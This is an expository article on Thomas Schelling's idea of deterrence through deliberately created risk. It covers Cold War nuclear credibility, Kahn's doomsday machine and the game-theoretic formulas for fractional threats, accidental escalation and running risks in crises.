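# The threat that leaves something to chance: deterrence by risk, between human veto and automatic retaliation

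## Why nuclear threats are hard to believe, and three ways to make them believable

In nuclear strategy, a state makes a threat that leaves something to chance when it creates a situation in which a rival's defiance may bring on nuclear war, whether or not anybody wants one by then. This differs from promising to start a war if the rival defies it. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the idea in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The corresponding practice, brinkmanship, is to deliberately create a recognisable, shared risk of war to make the other side give way. The subject seemed historical after the Cold War ended, but Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) note in *We haven't got but one more day* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and talk of conflict between the United States and China have revived interest in it.

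The difficulty Schelling addressed applies to all threats, whether they are meant to prevent an action (deterrence) or to bring one about or stop one under way (compellence, a word he coined). He illustrates the difference with two cars in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across the road deters, because the oncoming driver must decide whether to crash. Making a parked car move is harder, because the oncoming driver must be going so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent a collision. A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a deadline and often requires the threatener to begin the harm and continue it until the other side acts. Both kinds of threat also require an assurance that compliance will prevent or end the harm. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man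 a reason to stop only if stopping keeps him safe.

A threat is credible to the degree that its target believes the harm will follow if it defies the threat. Having the weapons is not enough to make a threat credible. Schelling points out that a threat can work even if carrying it out would ruin the threatener, provided the target believes it, but the prospect of ruin gives the target an excellent reason not to. The usual remedy is commitment, in which a state gives up options beforehand so that it must either do what it said or suffer serious consequences for failing to. An army that burns the bridge behind it has committed itself to fight, which leaves the enemy with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a battle.

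### When both sides can strike back

A state with a nuclear monopoly can threaten nuclear attack without endangering itself. The problem becomes acute when each side has a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing an enemy's first nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that no state acquires this ability just by owning bombs, and that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible". The test, according to the editors' introduction in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, is what a country would have left after an attack. Once both sides pass that test, a state that starts a nuclear war can expect to be among its victims.

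Suppose a rival ignores a nuclear threat and seizes some territory. The leader who made the threat can accept the loss, or can launch and lose the country as well. Launching is worse, and the rival knows this, so the rival had little reason to believe the threat.

The same reasoning applies even to retaliation for an attack on the homeland. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, observed that a president whose anger cooled would see that revenge undoes none of the damage (reprinted in *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's 2010 compilation of his writings). Few strategists worried much about this case, and they were probably right, because an attacker would have to risk its own cities on the chance that people who had just lost theirs would be calm enough not to retaliate. Schelling thought threats of this sort were believable without extra measures. In his example, nobody imagined that Churchill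 had recalculated the costs before saying that the British would fight on the beaches.

### The promise to defend Europe

Threats were hardest to believe in extended deterrence, when they were meant to protect another country. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France.

The United States had relied heavily on such threats since January 1954, when John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced the policy that became known as massive retaliation. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) defended the policy largely on grounds of cost. If the enemy could choose where and how to fight, he argued, America had to be ready to fight everywhere, with every kind of weapon. Security spending already exceeded $50 billion a year. He proposed to rely instead on a capacity to retaliate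 "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Ten weeks later Time, in *The New Focus* (1954), reported a confused national discussion of what he had meant.

A critique from that March, reprinted as Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), went to the weak point. Atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a power with a monopoly or a vast superiority; what if the other side can retaliate against the retaliation? The critique added that the policy would narrow America's choices. Washington had been able to ignore a local attack, resist it on the spot or bomb its source, and by cutting conventional forces Dulles was shrinking the middle option. (It also counted fifteen references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words, and replied that even a perpetual Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic one.)

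However, Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that restoring the middle option through readiness for limited war can weaken the threat of massive retaliation, because it leaves the defender a lesser evil to choose. Kahn thought no level of credibility would make a threat of general war over minor provocations comfortable for allies, who would find it too dangerous to live with if they believed it and feel unprotected if they didn't.

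De Gaulle raised this doubt with President Kennedy in Paris in 1961. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he said that the two superpowers could now destroy each other, and that he expected America to use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy answered that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, and that American troops were stationed in Europe so that an attack there would automatically be an attack on America. De Gaulle said he believed him but asked whether anyone could be certain. He added that in Kennedy's place, he would not know when to use the weapons. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, his colleague Couve de Murville calls the strategy of nuclear retaliation to save Europe "entirely unrealistic", though it had made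 sense while America was clearly ahead.

Kennedy asked in reply how France, which was building its own bomb, would persuade the Germans that it would use the bomb to defend them. De Gaulle could answer only that the Rhine is narrower than the Atlantic. He had already conceded that his doubt applied to every nuclear power, including France, so it did not rest on suspicion of American bad faith.

### Leaving the decision to a person

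One way to make a nuclear threat believable is to leave the decision with a leader and stake the leader's reputation on carrying it out. Schelling describes American commitments as interdependent, because if the United States fails to react in one place, the Soviet Union will not believe that it would react in another. A government can deliberately raise these stakes. Schelling reads the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as a public ritual meant to make retreat intolerably damaging.

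But a country can stake its reputation on only so many commitments. A legislature that passed such a resolution for every small territory would, in Schelling's phrase, "cheapen the currency". The limits of commitments are also vague, so a rival can wear them down in small steps, like a child who is told to stay out of the water and starts by dangling his feet. The West had a precise commitment to West Berlin but a loose one to the city as a whole, and it chose the lenient interpretation when the Wall went up.

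A leader can instead make a show of temper. In 1959 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word. Schelling agreed that such displays can impress people, but doubted that a government that has to look responsible could rely on them for long.

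This answer preserves the human veto, meaning that a person can still decline to carry out the threat when the moment comes. The veto protects everyone from a mistaken or pointless war, but it also means that a rival can always hope for what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

### Building a machine that nobody can stop

The opposite answer is to remove the veto. This is popularly illustrated by the game of chicken, which Russell compared to Dulles's brinkmanship in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Two drivers race towards each other along a white line, and the one who swerves is disgraced. Each would rather swerve than die, but hopes the other will swerve first. The New Statesman mentions a notorious way to win, which is to throw the steering wheel out of the window. The driver then doesn't have to persuade anyone that he is brave, because he can no longer swerve.

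Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen and still has time to turn. If both drivers do it, both die. Schelling set similar conditions for nations. He wrote that it would not be crazy for America to arrange matters so that it had to carry out its threat, if it could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and were in control of themselves.

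Kahn takes this logic to its extreme in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagines a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States, and goes off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil. Kahn says that, barring coding errors, this looks like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would also be killing his own population.

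He then tries to extend the device to lesser offences. America could publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world at any violation. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

Kahn meant the device as a caricature of current thinking, and he rejected it. He listed six qualities a deterrent should have: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four, but possible coding errors leave the fifth in doubt. His main objection is the lack of control. Deterrence might fail, however unlikely that is, and with this machine a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving the trigger back to leaders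 would not save the scheme, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. Most decision-makers, he thought, would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than build the machine. He found the same faults, in milder form, in what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy both countries if deterrence failed. The Soviet Perimeter system, which people often compare to his device, kept human beings in the process.

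### Creating a risk that nobody fully controls

Schelling's own answer starts from the fact that wars get out of hand. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but he says bluntly that they could die, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Nobody had specified what would come next. America would resist, and might try to retake the city or carry out a reprisal that provoked another. At some point the fight would no longer be about Berlin.

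This means the American president no longer has to convince the rival that he would choose the destruction of his country over the loss of a city. The rival can easily believe that he would let his soldiers shoot back, and it can work out for itself that shooting between nuclear powers might end in catastrophe. Even a cautious government cannot entirely remove that possibility. Schelling argues that even if Kennedy had promised restraint during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a single nuclear explosion on American soil might still have set off all-out war.

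Kahn disliked automatic destruction, but he also thought uncertain threats could deter. An enemy confident that America would never rationally use its weapons would still have to consider accident, irresponsibility or desperation. He thought that a small but certain punishment might deter criminals better, but that nations might respond more to "a small risk of utter destruction". That is a conjecture about how leaders weigh risks, and he had no nuclear war to check it against. The risk can also come true for a rival that has behaved well, and the more likely that is, the less reason the rival has to trust that good behaviour will keep it safe.

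### Certainty and control

How certain a punishment is and how far it is out of human hands can vary separately, as a few cases show. Discussions of these answers often confuse the two, understandably. When a threat amounts to committing suicide for an ally, the main doubt is whether a person would carry it out, so removing the person makes the punishment more certain.

| Arrangement | Chance that disaster follows defiance | Can a person still stop it? |
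|---|---|---|
| Leader answering a nuclear attack on the homeland | High | Yes |
| Leader defending a distant ally on reputation | Doubtful | Yes |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Near certain, barring faults | No |
| Sealed device that, once triggered, fires one time in ten | One in ten | No |
| Fighting that may escalate, as over Berlin | Above zero, hard to estimate | At first; less and less as it goes on |

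People tend to overlook the sealed device. It is as unstoppable as Kahn's machine, but nine times in ten nothing happens. Chance can also enter without anyone designing it. For example, a car with no steering wheel may run off the road before it hits anything. Schelling suggests that a state unable to afford fully reliable tripwires might do nearly as well with an occasional booby trap placed at random.

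Control over a threat also has degrees, because it depends on who can stop the threat from being carried out. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise against an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. The directive took the veto away from the cabinet and left it with every officer in the field. The resistance would still have depended on people rather than a machine, but none of them could have called it off for the rest.

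The Berlin garrison falls in the middle on both counts, and Schelling argues that such a threat may be good enough to deter a rival. Whether it is depends on how small a chance of disaster can outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, a relation he expressed in formulas.

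## How a small probability of disaster can be enough to deter

Schelling sets out the formulas in chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, using a game between two players, Row and Column. Column either complies with Row's demand or defies it, and Row then decides whether to punish defiance, which would hurt both of them. Before Column moves, Row can commit itself to a threat. X and Y are positive numbers.

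| What happens | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Column complies | 1 | 0 |
| Column defies and Row lets it pass | 0 | 1 |
| Column defies and Row punishes | −Y | −X |

If Row makes no threat, Column defies, because it can see that Row will then prefer 0 to −Y. Row gets 0, so a threat is worth making only if it gives Row more than 0 on average.

The ones and zeros only set the scale. X is how much worse punishment is for Column than complying, as a multiple of what Column would gain by getting away with defiance. It is large if the punishment is severe or the gain is small. Y is how much punishing Column hurts Row, as a multiple of what Row would gain from compliance.

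### The smallest threat that works

Suppose Row commits itself to punish defiance with probability π. When π is below one, this is what Schelling calls a fractional threat. Column gets 0 if it complies. If it defies, it gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −X with probability π, which averages out at (1 − π) − πX. Complying is better when that average is below zero, and this rearranges to

π > 1/(1 + X).

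If a challenger would lose 9 times as much in a disaster as it would gain from success, any probability of disaster above one in ten is enough to deter it. If it would lose 99 times as much, any probability above one in a hundred is enough. The argument that a small risk of nuclear war could deter a nuclear power is that few prizes are worth even a hundredth as much to a country as its own survival.

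The same arithmetic applies to policing. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), an inspector deters an agent by checking with a probability of at least b/γ, where b is the agent's gain from breaking the rule and γ is the penalty, so the inspector can check less often when the penalty is larger.

But a risk can also be too small to deter. Schelling imagines America threatening the Soviet Union with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. By his formula, that deters the Soviets only if X is above 19. He warns that reducing the risk to oneself also reduces it for the enemy, and that too much safety may weaken the threat.

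### Why not threaten certain punishment?

So far, Row has no reason to stop at a one-in-ten chance of punishment, because certain punishment would also deter Column and Row would never have to carry it out. Schelling contrasts threats with promises. A promise has to be kept when it succeeds, so promising too much is wasteful. Because a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, an excessive threat that succeeds is no worse for the person making it than a modest one. A man who has only a grenade but wishes he had tear gas can threaten with the grenade, and if the other person gives in, it doesn't matter that he had no tear gas.

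In chapter 7, Schelling argues that the larger threat can fail even if Row has bound itself completely and Column knows it. This is separate from the usual argument against the larger threat, which is that nobody would believe it. Row may have misjudged what Column wants, or failed to get its message across in time. Column may already have committed itself to defiance, or may be unable to comply. Schelling writes P for the probability that the threat fails for any such reason, and he assumes that P is the same whatever π is.

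Row's prospects are now easy to work out. With probability 1 − P, Column complies and Row gets 1. With probability P, Column defies anyway, and Row then loses Y with probability π. On average Row gets

1 − P − PπY.

This falls as π rises, so Row should choose the smallest π that still deters. For the threat to be worth making at all, the average has to be above zero, which means that

π < (1 − P)/(PY).

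Take X = 9, Y = 99 and P = 0.05, so that Row would lose ninety-nine times as much in a disaster as it hopes to gain, and one threat in twenty fails. A threat of certain punishment is then worth 1 − 0.05 − 4.95 = −4.0 to Row, which would do better to say nothing and accept the defiance. A threat with π just over 0.1 is worth about 1 − 0.05 − 0.495 = 0.455. Both threats deter Column whenever it can be deterred, though the second only barely does, and the second reduces the chance of disaster from one in twenty to about one in two hundred. Any π between 0.1 and about 0.19 leaves Row better off than making no threat.

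How much the fraction matters depends on P. With these values of X and Y, a threat sure to be carried out if defied is worth making only if it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and even then a fractional threat is better. If the failure rate is between 1 and about 9 per cent, only a fractional threat is worth making. Above about 9 per cent, Row has no threat worth making.

Schelling points out that chance isn't essential to this result. One could read π as the share of a maximum fine that both players must pay, and the algebra would be the same. What chance does is divide something that doesn't come in smaller sizes. Nobody can threaten a tenth of an all-out nuclear war, but a tenth of a chance of one has the same average cost. (The equivalence isn't perfect. Lowering the probability shrinks both players' expected losses in the same proportion, which a smaller punishment might not do.)

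### When the threat goes off by itself

Row can also suffer disaster even if the rival was willing to comply. For example, a gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he has a chance to surrender. This is inadvertent fulfilment, and Schelling gives it a separate formula that omits P.

His example is a watchdog. A dog that is more likely to bite intruders is probably also more likely to bite innocent passers-by, and he assumes the two probabilities rise in proportion. If Row punishes defiance with probability π, it also brings on the disaster by accident with probability απ, where α measures how indiscriminate the threat is. With α = 0.05, a dog that bites every intruder also bites one innocent passer-by in twenty.

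Since P is out of the picture, Column complies unless an accident happens first. Row gets 1 with probability 1 − απ and −Y with probability απ, so the threat is worth making if

(1 − απ) − απY > 0, or π < 1/(α(1 + Y)).

The upper limit contains 1 + Y instead of Y because an accident also costs Row the compliance it would otherwise have had. The lower limit is still 1/(1 + X), so a worthwhile threat has to fall between

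1/(1 + X) and 1/(α(1 + Y)).

There is room between the two only if α is below (1 + X)/(1 + Y). When X is 9 and Y is 99, α must be below 0.1. The table shows what happens on either side of that line. (At exactly π = 0.1 Column is indifferent, so read that row as a hair above it.)

| π | Column's average if it defies | Row's average if α = 0.05 | Row's average if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
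| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | −9 | −4 | −19 |

With α = 0.05, the window for π runs from 0.1 to 0.2. With α = 0.2, Row could tolerate a π of at most 0.05, which is too small to deter Column. No value of π would work in that case, so Row would need to lower α by training the dog better.

The condition on α also depends on how much each side cares about the dispute. If X and Y are equal, any α below one leaves a window. If the dispute matters far more to the rival than to the state making the threat, Y is much larger than X, and the threat must almost never misfire. This is a problem for extended deterrence, where the rival may want the territory more than the distant protector does.

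One can also think of α as a comparison between false alarms and correct detections. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) takes this approach to alliances. In its model, a coalition responds according to a voting rule fixed in advance, and the adversary attacks whenever its expected payoff is above zero, so the decision to attack again depends on a single threshold probability. The question is then which voting rules deter best.

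Schelling treats failed threats and accidents one at a time, but a real threatener faces both. In the same example, with π = 0.1, either P = 0.05 or α = 0.05 alone leaves Row with a gain of nearly half a point. Together they leave Row with about −0.04, slightly worse than making no threat.

### The driver and the hitchhiker

A watchdog's accidents are a side effect that its owner might hope to train away. In Schelling's other example, the threat depends on the risk of an accident. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who pushes the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window.

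The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car speeds up. Once it does, he needs a little time to understand and obey, and the driver needs a little time to slow down, and they may crash in the meantime. The driver therefore needs a speed at which a crash is possible but unlikely enough for him to bear for that interval. (If the hitchhiker holds out, the risk accumulates.)

Suppose instead that the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty. The driver would never have a reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know that and keep his gun. The driver can coerce him only because, at some speeds, a crash is possible but not certain.

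### How accidents look to the rival

Schelling leaves the lower limit on π unchanged when he brings in accidents. That is right if the accident would happen before Column has chosen, because it then threatens Column equally whatever it was going to do. But the danger may persist after Column complies, just as a dog may bite people who have just decided not to trespass. If a fraction α of the risk π remains, complying is worth −απX to Column instead of 0, and the lower limit rises to 1/(1 + (1 − α)X). With X = 9, an α of 0.05 raises the limit only from 0.1 to about 0.105, while an α of 0.5 raises it to 0.18. If α is 1, complying makes Column no safer, and no fractional threat can work.

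Dixit and colleagues see this danger in the Cuban missile crisis. Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviets had agreed to withdraw their missiles. If the Soviets had feared that Kennedy could not control men like LeMay, they would have gained nothing by giving in. Someone who threatens by raising a risk therefore has to be able to lower it quickly.

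A rival that expects disaster whether or not it complies may strike first. The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which the Soviets would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. If American forces were highly vulnerable to surprise attack, this probability could be so low that even an ambiguous warning would lead the Soviets to strike. He argued that placing unprotected missiles in Europe would lower the Soviets' critical risk and might also make them think an American attack more likely. Row's game has no option of striking first, so its formulas leave out the danger that a threat that might go off by itself will provoke a first strike.

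### When Row has the numbers wrong

In the model, Row does best by setting π just above 1/(1 + X) and worst by setting it just below, so it needs to know X accurately. Suppose Row believes X is 9 and sets π just over 0.1, but X is really 8. Column defies, because deterring it takes a risk of at least 0.111. Row now faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 99, an average of −9.9. That is much worse than the −4.0 it would have got from threatening certain punishment.

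Row can gain some protection by setting π higher. With P at 0.05, a π of 0.15 deters any rival whose X is above about 5.7, and the threat is still worth about 0.21. But Row can raise π in this way only up to 0.19.

The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship*, from *Games of Strategy*, applies the same reasoning to Cuba. Kennedy does not know whether he faces "soft" Soviets, who would rather withdraw than fight a nuclear war, or hard-liners, who would rather fight. The probability p of hard-liners corresponds to P. For soft Soviets, keeping the missiles in Cuba is worth 2, withdrawal −4 and war −8, so they withdraw only if the risk of war exceeds 60 per cent, which the chapter calls the "effectiveness condition". This threshold is alarmingly high because the payoffs make war only moderately worse than a humiliating withdrawal; a larger X would lower it. The risk must also stay below 0.375(1 − p)/p,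 the "acceptability condition", or Kennedy would do better to accept the missiles.

If p is below 0.27, Kennedy can tolerate even a threat of certain war. Between 0.27 and 0.38 he needs a threat that carries only a risk of war, and above 0.38 he should give in. The chapter supposes that he estimates p at 0.35 and creates a risk of 0.65, which is between the limits of 0.6 and 0.7. Small mistakes can ruin this plan. If the Soviets rate withdrawal at −5 instead of −4, they will defy any risk below 0.7. The risk is more than Kennedy should accept if p is really 0.4, or if an aggressive general has raised the risk to 0.8 without telling him.

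Kennedy put the chance that the blockade would lead to war at between one in three and even. *Brinkmanship* treats this as his estimate of p, which is a loose reading because p concerns Soviet preferences and Kennedy was talking about war. On that reading, he could not tell whether brinkmanship could work in his situation. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Ellsberg argued more generally that because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, logic cannot settle how to blackmail someone successfully, and "it is an art".

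### Whether a bigger threat fails less often

The advice to choose the smallest effective threat also depends on P staying the same as π changes. Schelling calls this a "somewhat special assumption" and illustrates it with burglars. It holds if some burglars steal for money and give up once the risk passes a certain level, while the rest steal for fun and would take any risk. If burglars instead vary gradually in how much risk they will run, each increase in the chance of arrest deters a few more of them. He thought the assumption more reasonable if threats fail because messages go astray, since what a message threatens doesn't affect whether it gets through.

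Ellsberg gives a reason to expect P to fall as π rises. He lists ways deterrence might fail even though it should hold by American estimates. The estimates may be wrong, circumstances may change, or the Soviets may act on impulse or lose control of subordinates. He thinks each is less likely when attacking looks much worse to the Soviets than waiting. A government with a lot to lose will also take more care to avoid accidents and hasty decisions.

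This margin is almost zero at the π that Schelling's formula gives, because Column only just prefers to comply. Suppose raising π from 0.1 to 0.15 reduced P from 5 per cent to 3. Row's average would rise from 0.455 to about 0.52, so the larger threat would be better. These figures for P are invented, and nobody has good ones for nuclear threats, but they show that Row shouldn't necessarily cut the risk to the minimum.

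### Accidents that do not shrink with the threat

Assuming that accidents are proportional to π favors Row, because Row can then make accidents as rare as it likes by making a smaller threat. But some accidents aren't proportional to π. A weapon kept ready to fire might go off through a fault even if its owner would almost never use it deliberately.

Suppose there is a fixed 1 per cent chance of such an accident, on top of the chance that depends on π. With Y at 99, that alone lowers Row's average payoff by a full point, which is the most it could gain from compliance. A fractional threat would then not be worth making, however small the fraction. Accidents might instead increase faster than π as a state loosens its controls, in which case a small threat would be safer than the formula implies. Records of actual accidents are evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

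### Setting the odds and having the rival believe them

Row also has to give up its veto once it has announced the odds, or the real π would be zero. The monitoring model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* has a milder version of this problem. When the inspector cannot formally commit to a rate of checking, whether a higher penalty reduces offences depends on how it uses the data it collects.

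The timing of the lottery also matters, because a fractional threat works only if Column knows the odds but not the outcome when it chooses. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), a study of games in which one player commits first and the other responds, distinguishes committing to odds from drawing lots over what to commit to. If Row draws lots in advance and Column sees the result, nine times in ten Column learns that no punishment is coming and defies. One time in ten, Column faces a threat of certain punishment, which is worth −4.0 to Row in the earlier example. Row's average is then −0.4, compared with 0.455 if Column has to choose without knowing the result.

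It is hard to see how a rival would learn the odds. A dial set to 0.1 looks much the same from outside as one set to 0.01, and experience reveals the difference only slowly. Schelling remarks that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that it is safe. Similarly, a state that has defied a threat three times without disaster has learned very little, because the probability of three quiet outcomes in a row is 73 per cent if the risk is one in ten each time and 97 per cent if it is one in a hundred. Row learns just as slowly about the risk it has created.

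For Dixit and colleagues, the difficult part of brinkmanship is keeping the probability of disaster between its upper and lower limits, since the method requires "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". No government has had a device for setting that probability, and Kennedy didn't know where his limits were. *Brinkmanship* advises starting with a risk that is almost certainly too small to work and raising it until the rival gives way or the threatener finds the danger intolerable, though the disaster may happen first.

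## Risk that runs until one side gives way

In chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the lottery takes place only after the rival defies the threat. In chapter 8, Schelling considers a risk that already exists when the rival has to decide and continues until the rival does what the threatener wants. This suits compellence, where the threatener often has to start the harm. Starting a nuclear war to compel a rival would be senseless, but creating a small risk of one might not be.

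In Schelling's example, two people are in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat so that it may tip over is more impressive. The rocker has no way of inflicting pain short of death, but a small probability of death is a close substitute. The danger has to be real, so a government has to do things that make everyone a little less sure of keeping the war under control, such as introducing new weapons, widening the area of fighting or taking on headstrong allies. It can't just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

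### A slope instead of a cliff edge

Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. A climber standing on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down a rival who is roped to him. The slope is also irregular, so neither the climber nor anyone watching knows quite how great the risk is, or how much a few more steps will add to it. If the brink were the sharp edge of a cliff, as the word suggests, the climber could stand there firmly and decide whether to jump. Going closer should not then frighten the rival much, because they would fall only if the climber jumped, and he has every reason not to.

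This changes the meaning of the common advice to keep the enemy guessing. A government that says its decision to retaliate will depend on how it feels at the time encourages the enemy to guess that it would rather not. Schelling thinks the advice makes sense only if the enemy is guessing about something other than the government's motives, such as whether a government already deeply involved in a place could still avoid a fight there.

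### The box with a roulette wheel

Schelling's ideal device for creating such a risk is a little black box containing a roulette wheel and a detonator that would unquestionably provoke total war. Its owner sets it down and tells the Soviets that the wheel will spin once a day, with a stated probability of starting the war. He also shows them that the box will run until they have met his demands, and that he can do nothing to stop it.

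If each spin has probability p of causing disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in n spins is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A risk that looks small on any one occasion adds up, as the table shows for two boxes that spin weekly.

| Time running | Total risk at 1% a week | Total risk at 5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 5% |
| 10 weeks | 10% | 40% |
| 26 weeks | 23% | 74% |
| 52 weeks | 41% | 93% |

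Schelling compares a 1 per cent weekly risk of an enormous disaster to steady damage of 1 per cent of that disaster each week, though he asks readers to take the equivalence very flexibly. Over a year, the steady damage would certainly add up to 52 per cent of the disaster, while the weekly risk would add up to a 41 per cent chance of the whole disaster, because it can happen only once.

Surviving one spin doesn't make the next one safer, so a rival facing the box has the same decision to make every day. It compares what it gains by holding out for one more day with that day's risk. Suppose a disaster would be ten thousand times as bad for the rival as another day in possession of the disputed territory would be good. If the daily risk is above about one in ten thousand, the rival then does better on any day by giving way than by holding out. A very small risk can be enough to make it give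 way if it has nothing else to wait for.

### Why a larger daily risk can defeat its purpose

An excessive deterrent threat does no harm if the rival obeys, but a risk that runs until one side gives way continues while the rival is complying. If a withdrawal takes a week and the daily risk of war is 0.1 per cent, the chance of war before the withdrawal is complete is about 0.7 per cent. That chance rises to 6.8 per cent with a daily risk of 1 per cent, and to 52 per cent with a daily risk of 10 per cent.

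In the earlier example, the threatener would lose 99 times as much in a disaster as it would gain from compliance. It can accept a total risk of at most 1 per cent, so even if the rival starts to withdraw immediately, the daily risk has to stay below about one in 700. A very high daily risk also takes away the rival's reason to comply, because at 50 per cent a day, a rival that starts withdrawing at once still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed within the week. Schelling concludes that with this kind of threat, a small probability is "a superior and necessary alternative" to a large one.

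A small daily risk can still add up to a large total risk. If the rival can't comply, or never will, the box runs until it goes off. In the earlier example, the threatener faced a 5 per cent chance that its threat would fail for such reasons. A fractional threat left it better off because disaster usually didn't follow even when the threat failed. With the box, disaster always follows such a failure, and only the date is random. The threatener therefore gets about −4.0 on average at best, the same as from a threat of certain punishment. Schelling says the tactic requires that the rival be able to comply soon enough to keep the cumulative risk tolerable.

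### What an off switch changes

In a footnote, Schelling suggests that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, although an off switch would seem to make it safer. An enemy who knows that the owner can't stop the box has less reason to test the owner's nerve, and such a test would prolong the danger for both of them.

Suppose the rival values keeping the territory a ninth as much as avoiding disaster, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each day that the owner will lose his nerve and turn the box off. Waiting one more day is then worth an extra 5 per cent of a ninth, or about 0.56 per cent of the value of avoiding disaster, so the rival would give in only if the daily risk of disaster were above that level. Without the switch, a daily risk of one in ten thousand was enough, so the switch has raised the necessary risk more than fiftyfold.

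The total risk also depends on how long the rival takes to give in. At 1 per cent a week, both sides face a total risk of 2 per cent if the rival gives in after two weeks, but 18 per cent if it holds out for twenty weeks in the hope that the owner will weaken.

However, an off switch also lets the owner stop the box as soon as the rival begins to withdraw, or on discovering that the rival can't do what the owner asked. So automation reduces the danger only if the rival is able to comply, believes the box is unstoppable, and would otherwise have played for time. A rival that wrongly thinks there is a hidden switch may wait for the owner to use it until the box goes off.

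Schelling says in another footnote that starting the reversible kind of risk doesn't necessarily win, because the opponent may stand firm in the hope that the initiator will back down. The initiator then has to win a "war of nerves". Schelling still counts this as an improvement, because the opponent would have won by default if the initiator hadn't acted, and now both sides have a reason to quit.

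His most vivid example of a running risk is partly reversible. A European country with a small nuclear force wants the Soviets out of Hungary. Every day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union, carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device that detonates the weapon somewhere unless someone shoots the missile down first. While these flights continue, nobody can be sure of preventing total war. But someone has to order each day's launch, so the Soviets can hope there won't be one tomorrow. Real crises are more like this than like the box, because either government can usually reduce the danger by conceding.

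### A contest in which both sides can quit

When both sides can end the danger by giving way, each has to judge how long the other will hold out. In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) treated this as what economists call a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the one that waits longer gets the prize. The political scientist Robert Powell developed several models of it over three decades. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) gives the plainest account.

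It starts from a precise definition of resolve. A state gains w if it prevails, loses s if it submits and loses d if the crisis ends in disaster. If it could be sure of prevailing by running a risk r, it would get w with probability 1 − r and −d with probability r. It would accept this as long as

w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s,

and the largest r that satisfies the condition is its resolve:

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

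With w and s both at 1 and d at 19, resolve is 2/20, or 10 per cent. If s, the loss from submitting, were 3 instead of 1, resolve would double to 20 per cent. Resolve is the threshold 1/(1 + X) from chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict* in different notation. In that chapter only Column had such a limit, which Row tried to exceed, whereas here both sides have one.

The risk that events get out of control rises as the crisis continues, and each state decides how high to let it go. The model assumes that the risk rises while both sides wait, though in reality a leader might still have to give the order. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are risks. The state willing to accept more risk wins the prize. The loser of an ordinary auction pays nothing, but here both states run the risk reached when the loser drops out.

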